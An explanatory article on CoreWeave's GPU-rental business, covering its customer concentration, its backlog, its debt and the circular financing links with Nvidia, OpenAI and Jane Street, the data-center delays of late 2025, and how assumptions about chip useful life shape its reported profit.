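# CoreWeave and the AI bubble debate: circular deals, debt and chip depreciation

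## CoreWeave's business and its dependence on a few customers

CoreWeave is an American company that rents out GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI models. Most of them come from Nvidia. Its customers include Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Analysts call it a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, unlike general cloud giants such as Microsoft and Amazon. It listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025. Revenue rose from $1.9 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, and the company expects $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, according to Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. CoreWeave lost money in both years, and it buys most of its equipment with borrowed money.

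Since the listing, investors and journalists have argued about what this growth shows. CoreWeave's managers point to long contracts with some of the world's richest companies and to more demand than they can serve. Critics say that a handful of customers supply most of the revenue, that the debt is too large, and that the chips may lose their value sooner than CoreWeave assumes in its accounts. Some also object to circular financing, in which a supplier or customer invests in a company that then does business with it.

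Critics who speak of an AI bubble mean that companies are spending more on chips and data centers than the users of AI will ever pay back, so the share prices and loans that depend on this spending would fall together once it slowed. CoreWeave became a test case because it has little business outside AI data centers. The newsletter Global Data Center Hub points out in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026) that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can build data centers with cash from their other operations, whereas a neocloud such as CoreWeave needs outside money for the same chips and power. Some investors treat the company as the "canary in the coal mine of the AI trade", according to Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026). Its shares rose 19% in August 2026, after a quarter in which the company used almost $6 billion more cash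 than it generated, and then lost more than 40% in October, according to trend's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026).

### From mining cryptocurrency to renting out GPUs

Three commodities traders, Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, founded the company in New Jersey in 2017 with Peter Salanki. They called it Atlantic Crypto and used GPUs to mine ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Prices crashed in 2018, and the following year the founders renamed the company CoreWeave and began renting out the GPUs they already owned. In 2022 they spent around $100 million on H100s, then Nvidia's fastest AI chips, so they had scarce hardware to rent when demand rose sharply. In August 2023 lenders led by Magnetar Capital and Blackstone agreed to lend CoreWeave $2.3 billion against its H100s, which nobody had used as collateral before.

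Larger deals have since followed much the same steps. The customer signs a take-or-pay contract, under which it pays for the capacity CoreWeave makes available, whether or not the customer uses it. These contracts generally run for one to six years, and customers often prepay, according to the annual report for 2025 as reproduced in *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, an unsigned compilation of the company's disclosures. Such committed contracts brought in 98% of that year's revenue.

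After signing the contract, CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose subsidiary, a separate company that holds the chips, contracts and loan for one deal. The subsidiary takes out a delayed draw term loan (DDTL), which it draws in stages as it buys equipment, and pledges its assets to the lenders. The chips go into a data center, which CoreWeave often leases. A lease may cover only a powered shell, a completed building with power and network connections whose interior the tenant must fit out before installing its computers. The customer then starts paying fees, which go first to operating expenses and the lenders, and the parent company receives what is left.

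In principle, this order protects CoreWeave, because it borrows for chips only after a customer has promised to pay for them. But the company wrote in the annual report that it expected to commit to long-term power supply and other costs at new sites before it had customers for them. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Intrator, now chief executive, told analysts that more than 1 gigawatt of data-center power under contract was still available to sell. CoreWeave also spreads the cost of its chips over a useful life of six years in its accounts, so when a shorter contract ends, it needs a renewal or another customer.

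CoreWeave uses up cash for as long as it grows, because it pays for chips at the start and collects the fees over years. In the third quarter of 2026, by Global Data Center Hub's figures, operations brought in $1.98 billion and equipment cost $9.44 billion. The shortfall was $7.47 billion, up from $4.71 billion in the first quarter and $5.74 billion in the second. One would expect a widening shortfall from either a sound company adding capacity quickly or one that is overbuilding, so telling which CoreWeave is depends largely on its contracts and who signed them.

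### The listing of March 2025

Investors were already wary when CoreWeave went public. The company had hoped to raise $2.7 billion, but it cut the offering to $1.5 billion on 27 March 2025 and began trading the next day. The sale brought in about $1.42 billion after underwriters' fees, according to the cash-flow statement published that November (CoreWeave, 2025). In 2024 the company had invested $8.7 billion, nearly all of it in equipment, while its operations generated $2.7 billion in cash. At that rate, the proceeds of the listing would have covered about two months of investment.

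CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024 and that its top two customers together supplied 77%. The company lost $863 million that year. It also had material weaknesses in its financial controls, including too few qualified accounting and finance staff, and had not fixed them by the end of 2025.

On 10 March, CoreWeave disclosed a contract under which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, committed to pay it up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030. OpenAI also received CoreWeave shares, as the next section discusses. The contract was the first big step in reducing CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft, but it added a dependence on OpenAI, which was financially much weaker than Microsoft.

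### How much revenue comes from the largest customers

CoreWeave discloses the share of every customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue.

| Period | Largest customer | Other customers at 10% or more | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | 21% and 17% | 73% |
| 2024 | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| 2025 | 67% | none | 67% |
| April–June 2026 | 36% | 26% and 10% | 72% |
| July–September 2026 | 30% | 24% | 54% |

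Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in each of the three full years. Its share rose in 2025 even though CoreWeave signed other customers that year. At the end of December, Microsoft owed 68% of CoreWeave's unpaid invoices.

CoreWeave argues that its dependence on a few customers should be judged by its revenue backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rather than by its current revenue. On the November 2025 call, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said that no single customer made up more than about 35% of the backlog. The figure had been about 50% a quarter earlier and about 85% at the start of the year. But in that same quarter, one customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 67% of revenue.

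Both figures can be true because they describe different years. Revenue measures what CoreWeave delivered during the quarter, much of it to Microsoft, whose master agreement dates from February 2023. Backlog is what CoreWeave has promised to deliver later, and it includes a contract as soon as it is signed, often long before the first chip is running. When Meta committed to pay up to $14.2 billion in September 2025, every other customer's share of the backlog shrank immediately, while revenue for the quarter hardly changed. The revenue share is therefore the better guide to what CoreWeave would lose if Microsoft cancelled next month, and the backlog is the better guide to 2028, provided that CoreWeave delivers and the customers pay.

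CoreWeave has mostly been right on this point. Its two largest customers supplied 30% and 24% of revenue between July and September 2026, whereas the largest alone had supplied 67% a year earlier. The newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, took the latest shares from the quarterly report that CoreWeave filed on 12 November 2026.

CoreWeave identifies customers by letter in the report and warns that a letter may stand for a different customer than in an earlier period. Sean therefore cautions against concluding that the 67% customer has become the 24% customer. It does seem safe to conclude that whoever supplied 67% of revenue in 2025 now supplies at most 30%, since no customer exceeded that share. But quarterly revenue grew from $1.37 billion to $3.66 billion in the meantime, so 67% of the old figure is about $915 million, while 24% of the new one is about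 $880 million and 30% is about $1.1 billion. If Microsoft is one of the two customers, it may be paying roughly what it paid before while the rest of the business has grown.

Customers that each supplied less than 10% of revenue together paid about $1.68 billion in the quarter, more than CoreWeave's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. But about 90% of the increase in total revenue came from existing customers, so the broader spread owes more to their larger purchases than to new customers. CoreWeave also still depends heavily on two buyers, which supplied 54% of revenue. It wrote in its annual report that it expects concentration to continue because its contracts with its largest customers are so long.

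### What the backlog contains

CoreWeave's backlog more than doubled in the year to September 2026, from $55.6 billion to $132.5 billion. It was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), and nearly $100 billion by March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported $104.2 billion for June, excluding roughly $25 billion of net new commitments from the first weeks of the next quarter. Those commitments explain most of the increase from June to September.

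Meta accounts for a large part of the increase. It added $21 billion to its commitments in April 2026, bringing its two announced commitments to about $35 billion. That is 27% of the September 2026 backlog, before subtracting anything CoreWeave has already delivered. Meta may well become CoreWeave's main customer later this decade, as Microsoft was in 2025. The AI search company Perplexity signed in March 2026, and Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement in April for GPUs to run its Claude models. Jane Street, a trading firm, committed $6 billion, and CoreWeave reported that the firm also invested $1 billion in it.

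CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog includes remaining performance obligations, which are contracted work still to be delivered, and further amounts that the company estimates it will earn under committed contracts. At the end of 2025, the remaining performance obligations came to $60.7 billion and the estimated amounts to about $6 billion. Both depend on CoreWeave delivering the service.

CoreWeave needs electricity to deliver the capacity it has sold, but in September 2026 it had only a little over 1.7 gigawatts of power in use, compared with more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. Global Data Center Hub stresses that backlog becomes revenue only after the power is on, the racks are in place and the customer has accepted the capacity.

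Some evidence suggests that CoreWeave is turning the $60.7 billion into revenue as planned. It expected to convert 43% by the end of 2027, or about $13 billion a year, and its forecast for 2026 alone is now $13 billion to $13.3 billion. But the comparison is imperfect because the 2026 forecast also includes contracts signed since then and reflects higher prices. Management told analysts that it had raised prices by about 25% across its products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. When the company lifted its revenue forecast in November, it left its year-end target for power in use unchanged.

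### Whether the customers can pay

A take-or-pay contract protects CoreWeave if a customer needs less computing than it expected, but offers much less protection if the customer runs out of money. The second risk hardly matters with Microsoft and Meta, which can pay from the cash their existing businesses generate. In November 2025 Agrawal said that investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, accounted for more than 60% of the backlog.

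That left up to 40% with weaker or unrated customers, and OpenAI probably made up most of it. After the March 2025 contract, OpenAI increased its commitments twice, the second time by up to $6.5 billion, which brought the total to as much as $22.4 billion. CoreWeave seems to have counted less than that in its backlog. The full amount would have been 40% of the backlog in September 2025, but no customer exceeded about 35%. OpenAI had used too little of its capacity by then to explain the difference, since it supplied less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

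OpenAI's $22.4 billion in commitments works out to about $3.6 billion a year if spread evenly from March 2025 to May 2031, when the last of the contracts with a published end date expires. That annual figure equals 70% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. OpenAI has been running at a loss, so its ability to keep paying depends on continued funding from investors and lenders as well as on its own sales. CoreWeave warned in its annual report that private and early-stage customers may carry a higher risk of insolvency, and gave OpenAI as the example. OpenAI's share of the backlog has since fallen to at most 17%, unless it has signed further contracts.

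Prepayments reduce the risk further, because a customer can't default on money it has already paid. The balance of customer prepayments grew by $2.13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than CoreWeave's entire operating cash flow, and Intrator expects about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Customers can still fail to pay the rest of their bills, and CoreWeave has to deliver the service on time to earn what it has received.

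CoreWeave could also rent a failed customer's chips to somebody else. In August 2026 Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", and in such a market CoreWeave could probably find a replacement without much difficulty, even for a block as large as OpenAI's. But OpenAI is most likely to stop paying when investors have lost faith in AI companies generally, and other customers would also be scarce then. By September 2026 CoreWeave was serving nine of the ten leading AI labs. It had many more customers than when it went public, but most of them depended on the same demand.

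## The charge that the money moves in circles

CoreWeave's main supplier and several of its customers have also put money into it or into one another, and critics ask how much of the demand would exist without that money. Nvidia has the most links. It sells CoreWeave its GPUs, owns part of the company, has rented GPUs back from it and has promised to buy capacity that other customers do not take. The main deals, apart from CoreWeave's purchases of GPUs, are these:

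| Date | Deal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia buys CoreWeave shares | $100 million |
| 2023 | Nvidia agrees to rent GPUs from CoreWeave | $1.3 billion over four years (reported) |
| March 2025 | OpenAI receives CoreWeave shares alongside its first contract | $350 million |
| September 2025 | Nvidia agrees to buy unsold CoreWeave capacity until April 2032 | up to $6.3 billion |
| January 2026 | Nvidia buys CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each | $2 billion |
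| April 2026 | Jane Street buys CoreWeave shares and commits $6 billion for computing | $1 billion in shares |
| December 2026 | Jane Street agrees to buy CoreWeave shares with warrants | $3 billion |

The public learned of the rental deal only in March 2025, when The Information reported it about two weeks before CoreWeave's listing. Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave also grew. It was about 7% at the end of June 2025, according to *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025), and 11% after the January 2026 purchase, according to an American Prospect article quoted in *The Nvidia B-Plot, Featuring Magnetar Capital and CoreWeave* (Heer, 2026).

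Nvidia may never have to pay anything under the September 2025 capacity backstop, because it must buy only capacity that other customers don't buy, and only under certain conditions. *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 that its commitments to neoclouds take effect once the neocloud has raised the money for its equipment and the data center is running. If those terms apply to CoreWeave, the backstop protects it against a shortage of customers but not against construction delays or a failure to raise money.

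OpenAI's shares in CoreWeave were worth about 3% of the $11.9 billion contract it signed at the time, so they look more like a discount for a large customer than a way to fund its payments. But OpenAI has also raised money from Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer in 2025, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and The Information noted that at least part of this came back to Microsoft as spending on its Azure cloud. Nvidia joined a $6.6 billion funding round for OpenAI in October 2024 and announced a further $100 billion investment in September 2025. Money could therefore pass from Nvidia to OpenAI, from OpenAI to CoreWeave, and from CoreWeave back to Nvidia.

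Jane Street is a CoreWeave customer that also finances the company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a financial newsletter, explains in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* that Jane Street agreed in December 2026 to buy 50 million units at $60 each. Each unit consists of one share and a warrant, the right to buy another share at $95 until December 2031. CoreWeave described the $60 as a 25% premium to the market price. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the warrant alone is worth $18 to $32, which leaves $28 to $42 for a share that had last traded at $47.94, so Jane Street seems to have bought at a discount. Its total investment of $4 billion equals two-thirds of what it has committed to pay CoreWeave for computing.

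Some critics of these arrangements think the deals make demand look larger than it is. Others think Nvidia's backing lets CoreWeave borrow more cheaply than its own finances justify, or fear that if one company failed, the rest would get into financial trouble too.

### Whether the deals exaggerate demand

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This is a weaker claim than saying the demand is false. Demand would be false in the relevant sense only if Nvidia's money came back to it through sales that would not otherwise have happened.

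The rental deal is probably the clearest case of Nvidia creating business for its own customer. Spread evenly over four years, the $1.3 billion comes to $325 million a year, or about 17% of CoreWeave's 2024 revenue. CoreWeave's second-largest customer that year, which supplied 15% of revenue (about $290 million), may well have been Nvidia. The Information said the deal gave CoreWeave "an invaluable early boost" and helped it win further business. However, $325 million is only 2.5% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026.

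Kahn also estimated how much money went from CoreWeave to Nvidia. By September 2025 CoreWeave had bought at least 250,000 Nvidia GPUs, which at about $30,000 each would have cost $7.5 billion. He concluded that all the money Nvidia had invested in CoreWeave had in essence come back to it as revenue. That is fair, but most of the money for the GPUs came from elsewhere. Nvidia's 2023 investment and the whole rental deal add up to $1.4 billion. Even if Nvidia had also bought every share in the 2025 listing, its money would have covered less than 40% of the cost of the GPUs. Kahn thought such financing accounted for a relatively small share of Nvidia's sales.

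The charge has become harder to sustain as CoreWeave's customers have changed. Meta has now committed to spend more with CoreWeave than OpenAI has. It can pay without outside money, and it doesn't appear in the table above. Meta could still misjudge how much computing it will need, but Nvidia would not have funded that mistake.

Among the customers, the charge is most plausible for OpenAI. Kahn cites an estimate by NewStreet Research that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI will lead to $35 billion of GPU purchases or lease payments. CoreWeave would receive only some of that spending, and it depends less on OpenAI than it did in 2025.

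Intrator said at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco in late 2025 that calling the deals circular was "the incorrect way of looking at it" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave’s CEO sees a ‘violent change’*). He argued that demand had outrun supply so violently that companies could cope only "by working together". He said the head of a mining company had recently told him that miners and their customers needed to cooperate in the same way to produce enough metal. He complained that when he made that argument about AI, people accused him of being in a circular economy.

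A shortage explains why Nvidia would want its chips in data centers that can switch them on quickly, but not why it should also supply money, because a seller with more orders than chips can choose buyers who have cash. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, reportedly made much the same point to neocloud executives in Berlin that October. He told them "I don't even need you guys" and said Elon Musk wanted the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dina (2026) summarizes in *‘I don’t even need you guys’*.

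If Huang meant it, Nvidia hardly needed circular deals to sell its chips. But the Journal also reported that he had told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, leaving Nvidia with more wafers and memory than it needed. That would give Nvidia a good reason to keep the neoclouds in business, since they buy mostly from Nvidia.

### Whether Nvidia's backing makes borrowing too cheap

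Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compares Nvidia's investments to parents co-signing a mortgage. The backing makes lenders more confident that they will be repaid, so they charge less interest. Kahn reported that startups had often paid up to 15% interest to finance data centers, while a company like Microsoft paid 6% to 9%, and that Nvidia's backing had brought CoreWeave's and OpenAI's rates closer to Microsoft's. On $10 billion of debt, a fall from 15% to 9% saves $600 million a year. At the lower rate, CoreWeave can afford to build data centers that would lose money at the higher one.

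The comparison overstates what Nvidia has promised. A parent who co-signs a mortgage owes all of it if the child stops paying, but owning shares in CoreWeave does not make Nvidia liable for its debts. Nvidia can lose what it paid for the shares, and it may have to buy up to $6.3 billion of capacity. Lenders also rely on CoreWeave's customers. The December 2026 loan, for example, depends on Meta's contract. Nvidia's support has not kept all of CoreWeave's borrowing cheap either. CoreWeave's newest debt cost 9.12% by September 2026, according to *Circular Financing, and One Company in the Middle of It* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

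Intrator also argues that Nvidia's stake is too small to matter. CoreWeave planned $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending for 2026, so the $2 billion Nvidia invested in January would cover about 5% of it. The rest had to come from lenders, customers, other shareholders and CoreWeave's own operations. This is good evidence against the idea that CoreWeave buys its chips mainly with Nvidia's money.

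But the calculation treats a dollar from a shareholder like a dollar from a lender. Lenders advance only part of the price of equipment, and CoreWeave has to find the rest. If they fund 70%, every $30 of equity supports $100 of purchases, so Nvidia's investment can support

$2 billion ÷ 0.30 ≈ $6.7 billion

of equipment. That is 17% to 18% of the year's planned capital spending. It would be about a quarter of the spending on equipment alone if CoreWeave's budget resembled that of a typical AI campus, where computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost, as Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout*. CoreWeave leases many of its buildings, so its equipment share is probably higher and the fraction somewhat lower.

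Much of the $6.7 billion would go to Nvidia. If Nvidia received half, it would make more than $3.3 billion in sales after investing $2 billion, and it would still own the shares. But the value of those shares had fallen to about $1.1 billion at the last price before the December offering.

The larger figure probably overstates Nvidia's influence, because it rests on the assumption that nobody else would have bought the shares, and Jane Street invested $1 billion only three months later. But Cape Fear Advisors points out that Nvidia and Jane Street both also did business with CoreWeave. Together they account for $6 billion of share purchases in 2026, including the December deal, while CoreWeave raised only about $650 million by selling shares at market prices in the fourth quarter. So although outsiders provide most of CoreWeave's money, they have provided little of its recent equity, on which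 the loans depend.

Cape Fear Advisors judges circular financing by whether anyone outside the circle sets the price. It does not object to the practice itself. Suppliers have long financed their customers, and a bank that lends money for a house also ends up with a claim on the house. By the newsletter's standard, CoreWeave's shares raise less concern than the rental deal and the backstop, which Nvidia and CoreWeave negotiated between themselves. Investors trade the shares every day and have pushed the price down sharply since Nvidia's purchase.

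Nvidia has since become more cautious. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors in November 2026 that it would look very closely at whether companies and their plans were sound before supporting them. 박 reported that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter. CoreWeave still raised about $9.5 billion from loans, share sales and customer prepayments by early December without announcing any new money from Nvidia. It seems able to raise money without Nvidia's further help, though it had to give Jane Street valuable warrants to do so.

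### The comparison with telecom suppliers around 2000

During the dot-com boom, Nortel, Lucent and Cisco lent money to young telecom companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. This is known as vendor financing. Just before the crash of 2001, Kahn writes, the financing that Cisco and Nortel had extended to customers exceeded 10% of annual revenue. For the five largest equipment makers together, it exceeded 123% of their earnings. The telecom companies installed far more fiber than anyone needed, many of them went bankrupt, and the suppliers were left with bad loans. Networking equipment businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade.

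Like these suppliers, Nvidia helps a customer pay for its products, but it has bought CoreWeave's shares instead of lending it money. Equity gives a struggling customer a cushion because, unlike a loan, it does not have to be repaid. If CoreWeave failed, its outside lenders would bear most of the loan losses, the kind that Nortel and Lucent had to bear themselves. Nvidia is therefore safer than the telecom suppliers were. Demand also looks different, at least for now, because CoreWeave has had almost no spare capacity, whereas telecom companies had large amounts of idle fiber.

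Some telecom companies, including Global Crossing, went further. They paid another company for services while that company agreed to buy equipment of exactly equal value, often at the end of a quarter to meet sales targets. Nvidia's rental deal with CoreWeave slightly resembles this, since each company bought from the other, but the amounts were far from equal, at $1.3 billion in one direction and about $7.5 billion in the other.

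The comparison fits Nvidia's guarantees for other companies better than it fits CoreWeave. By November 2026 Nvidia's maximum exposure under such guarantees had reached $118 billion, according to 박. That is about 25% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the latest quarter's pace, compared with the 10% that Kahn gives for Cisco and Nortel. Because Nvidia is so profitable, the exposure is only about 38% of its annual operating profit. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia pays nothing on a guarantee unless somebody defaults. Most of the exposure comes from a single guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI has signed a lease.

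### What would happen if one company failed

If OpenAI stopped paying its bills, CoreWeave would lose an average of about $3.6 billion a year. It could offer the idle capacity to Nvidia, but Nvidia's $6.3 billion commitment, spread from September 2025 to April 2032, averages just under $1 billion a year, or about a quarter of the gap. Nvidia would also face claims under its Ohio guarantee and losses on its shares in both companies. Microsoft would lose money on its OpenAI investment and lose some Azure revenue.

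Nvidia could easily afford the $6.3 billion it committed to the CoreWeave arrangement, which is about one week of its current operating profit. But that profit comes from AI spending, which would probably be falling if Nvidia had to pay. The backstop is therefore worth more if CoreWeave loses a customer because of its own problems than in a general slump.

If CoreWeave failed, it could hurt other companies by pushing down the price of used chips. Lichtenberg notes that critics warn lenders might dump large numbers of GPUs on the market if CoreWeave could not refinance its debt or lost a key client. Other neoclouds have borrowed against similar chips, so their collateral would lose value, and Nvidia would have to compete with cheap used versions of its own products.

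The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, says these links could limit the damage to the financial system in a downturn because large companies that have backed smaller ones could absorb losses, according to its November 2026 report as summarized in 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*. But those large companies may have far more at risk than the debts on their balance sheets. The report counted more than $3 trillion of take-or-pay contracts, guarantees and leases that have yet to start at seven large technology companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Fed governor Michael Barr warned that this lack of transparency can make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

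*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the $3 trillion total from the seven companies' filings and found that guarantees for other companies make up only about 4% of it. Most of the rest is the seven companies' own leases and orders. This makes a chain of defaults running from one guarantor to the next look less likely than the total suggests. The breakdown is less reassuring about a general fall in AI spending, in which CoreWeave would lose customers and find its debt harder to refinance even if none of its customers or suppliers owned shares in it.

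## The guidance cut of November 2025 and the dispute over how long chips last

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion down to $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion, and its capital spending forecast from $20 billion to $23 billion down to $12 billion to $14 billion (Fortune, 2025). At the midpoint, the revenue forecast fell by only 3%, but the spending forecast fell by about 40%. The shares fell about 16% the next day.

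The cut in spending was less drastic than it looked. CoreWeave counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service, and until then records it as construction in progress. That balance had grown by $2.8 billion in three months to $6.9 billion. Agrawal said on CoreWeave's earnings call that most of the missing spending would appear as construction in progress at the end of the year and become capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. The cash-flow statement in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* supports his explanation. The company paid $10.3 billion for property and equipment that year and recorded $11.2 billion of liabilities for further additions. It had evidently kept buying chips but lacked finished buildings to put them in.

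### The late buildings and the failed bid for Core Scientific

Intrator blamed an outside developer that was late with powered shells. He said electricity itself was plentiful and would remain so for a couple of years. When an analyst asked whether the developer was Core Scientific, he declined to discuss any particular company.

CoreWeave had just failed to buy Core Scientific, which converts bitcoin mines into AI data centers. The two companies had agreed in July 2025 on a takeover that CoreWeave said would make its expansion less risky. But Core Scientific's shareholders did not approve the $9 billion deal, according to CoStar News' *AI data center owner Core Scientific's stock rises after it walks away* (2025). The shareholders thought the offer undervalued the company's growth prospects, and CoreWeave refused to raise it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

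Intrator told analysts that losing the deal would not hurt CoreWeave's growth, but CoreWeave still depended heavily on Core Scientific. It leased about 590 megawatts from Core Scientific, as much as it had running at all its sites combined. That was about 20% of its contracted power, and Intrator said no provider had a larger share.

On 15 December, The Wall Street Journal gave a fuller account of the delay. Rain and wind had kept contractors from pouring concrete at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, and set the work back about 60 days, according to the summary in The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025). Completion of the 260-megawatt site, which CoreWeave planned to rent to OpenAI, slipped by several months. Blockspace's *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* also mentions an alleged transformer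 fire.

Summer weather can't be the whole explanation, because signs of trouble had appeared much earlier. In February 2025 Core Scientific postponed a data center, probably Denton, from 2025 to early 2026, according to iTiger's *US AI Data Center Narrative Shifts*. The same article cites unnamed sources who said Microsoft had scaled back its contracts with CoreWeave because of delays at Denton, before OpenAI agreed to use the site. If they are right, CoreWeave had already lost business over Denton months before it issued the forecast it cut in November.

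### Whether management's account held up

CoreWeave's managers told investors that the problem affected only one site, that the customer's contract kept its full value, and that most of the delay would be over by the end of March 2026.

The claim that only one site was late was the least accurate. On the call, Intrator described "a problem at one data center", although he and Agrawal also referred to a single provider. The next day he told CNBC that the delay was at "a singular data center", then corrected this to a single data center provider. The presenter Jim Cramer replied that sites in Texas, Oklahoma and North Carolina were late and that all of them were connected to Core Scientific, according to CNBC's *CoreWeave CEO responds to data center delays as stock plunges*. Delays at several of a provider's sites are a bigger problem than a delay at one wet building site, especially when that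 provider supplies a fifth of the contracted power.

The customer agreed to take delivery later and to extend the end date by the same amount, so CoreWeave kept the contract's full value but would collect it later. If the customer was OpenAI, as the reporting on Denton suggests, more of the money now depends on OpenAI's finances around 2030. The delay may also be one reason OpenAI supplied less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025.

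The company met its lowered targets. Revenue for 2025 was $5.13 billion, near the top of the new range and only $20 million below the bottom of the old one. CoreWeave added about 260 megawatts in the fourth quarter and ended the year with more than 850 megawatts running, as it had forecast. But Agrawal told analysts in February 2026 that the new capacity had started up at the end of the quarter and would earn its revenue in 2026, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*.

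Only a few racks had arrived at Denton by November. By the end of December, CoreWeave had installed more than 16,000 GPUs there and had brought over 2,000 of them online in a single day, according to internal messages seen by The Information and described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). That was still a small part of the site's capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 37 megawatts support about 15,000 recent Nvidia chips at Marble, North Carolina, another Core Scientific site. At the same ratio, 16,000 chips would use about 40 of Denton's 260 megawatts.

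Epoch AI lists Denton as operational with 262 megawatts of computing power, in an entry whose latest satellite image dates from 4 July 2026. The site was therefore complete by about mid-2026, though how much of it was running by the end of March is less clear. Marble had two of its three halls in March, and Core Scientific reported in early May that it had handed over the whole site. Management's timetable seems to have been slightly optimistic but broadly right. Core Scientific billed its customers for a total of 485 megawatts at the end of September 2026, according to Baxtel's *Core Scientific*, so CoreWeave was still waiting for at least 105 of the 590 megawatts it had leased by November 2025. Some of that may not have been due by then.

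Intrator argued that such delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. The figures support him, since Denton's 260 megawatts equaled 44% of the power CoreWeave had running in September 2025 but only about 15% a year later. However, Intrator's example was a 100-megawatt site that opened a week or two late, while Denton was more than twice that size and months late.

Shareholder Raymond Masaitis sued CoreWeave, Intrator, Agrawal and co-founder Brannin McBee on 12 January 2026. In *Class Action Complaint* (2026), he argued that the company had promised more capacity than it could deliver, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026). The shares had risen nearly 350% after the listing before tumbling.

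KTMC, a law firm that represents investors, describes a similar suit in the same New Jersey court, under another case number, in *CoreWeave, Inc. (NASDAQ: CRWV) Securities Fraud Class Action*. The plaintiffs allege that CoreWeave understated the risk of relying on a single data center supplier. Investors applied to lead the case in March 2026, and KTMC lists it as ongoing.

Part of the suit looks weak. The plaintiffs contend that investors learned only on 11 November that the delay concerned a provider rather than one data center, but the transcript shows both executives referring to a single provider the day before. The early warnings are harder for CoreWeave to rebut. KTMC cites the Journal's finding that Core Scientific began flagging delays nine months before the December article, which would be around March 2025, well before CoreWeave gave investors the higher forecast.

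### How useful life changes reported profit

While CoreWeave waited for buildings, its undelivered chips were getting older, but they added nothing to its depreciation, the yearly charge for the cost of equipment. Depreciation begins only when the equipment enters service. CoreWeave then charges an equal amount in each year of a six-year useful life. It used five years until January 2023, when it lengthened the period, citing advances in hardware performance, software and data center design. Better hardware performance is an odd reason, since faster new hardware also makes old hardware obsolete.

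Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment that earns $3 billion a year after running costs. The chosen useful life makes a large difference to the profit it reports in the early years, before interest and tax:

| Useful life | Depreciation a year | Reported profit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.67 billion | $1.33 billion |
| 4 years | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 3 years | $3.33 billion | loss of $0.33 billion |

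The company spends $10 billion on equipment in every row. If the equipment keeps earning $3 billion a year for six years, total profit is also the same, $8 billion, because a company that uses a shorter life has no depreciation left to charge in the later years.

But if the equipment stops earning after four years, total profit is only $2 billion. A company that assumed six years would by then have reported $5.33 billion in profit, and it would have to write off the equipment's remaining book value of $3.33 billion at once. Investors who bought its shares because of the early profits would have paid too much.

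CoreWeave recorded no material write-downs between 2023 and 2025, but this is weak evidence that its chips are holding their value. Accounting rules require a write-down only when the cash a company expects from a group of assets falls below their book value, with no discount for how long the cash takes to arrive. A group of chips can therefore become a poor investment well before a write-down is required.

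The choice of useful life matters more to CoreWeave than to most companies. Its depreciation and amortization came to $2.45 billion in 2025, or 48% of revenue. If nearly all of that came from equipment depreciated over six years, a four-year life would have added about $1.2 billion in expense and roughly doubled the year's net loss of $1.17 billion. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because some of the total came from software, building improvements and acquired technology.

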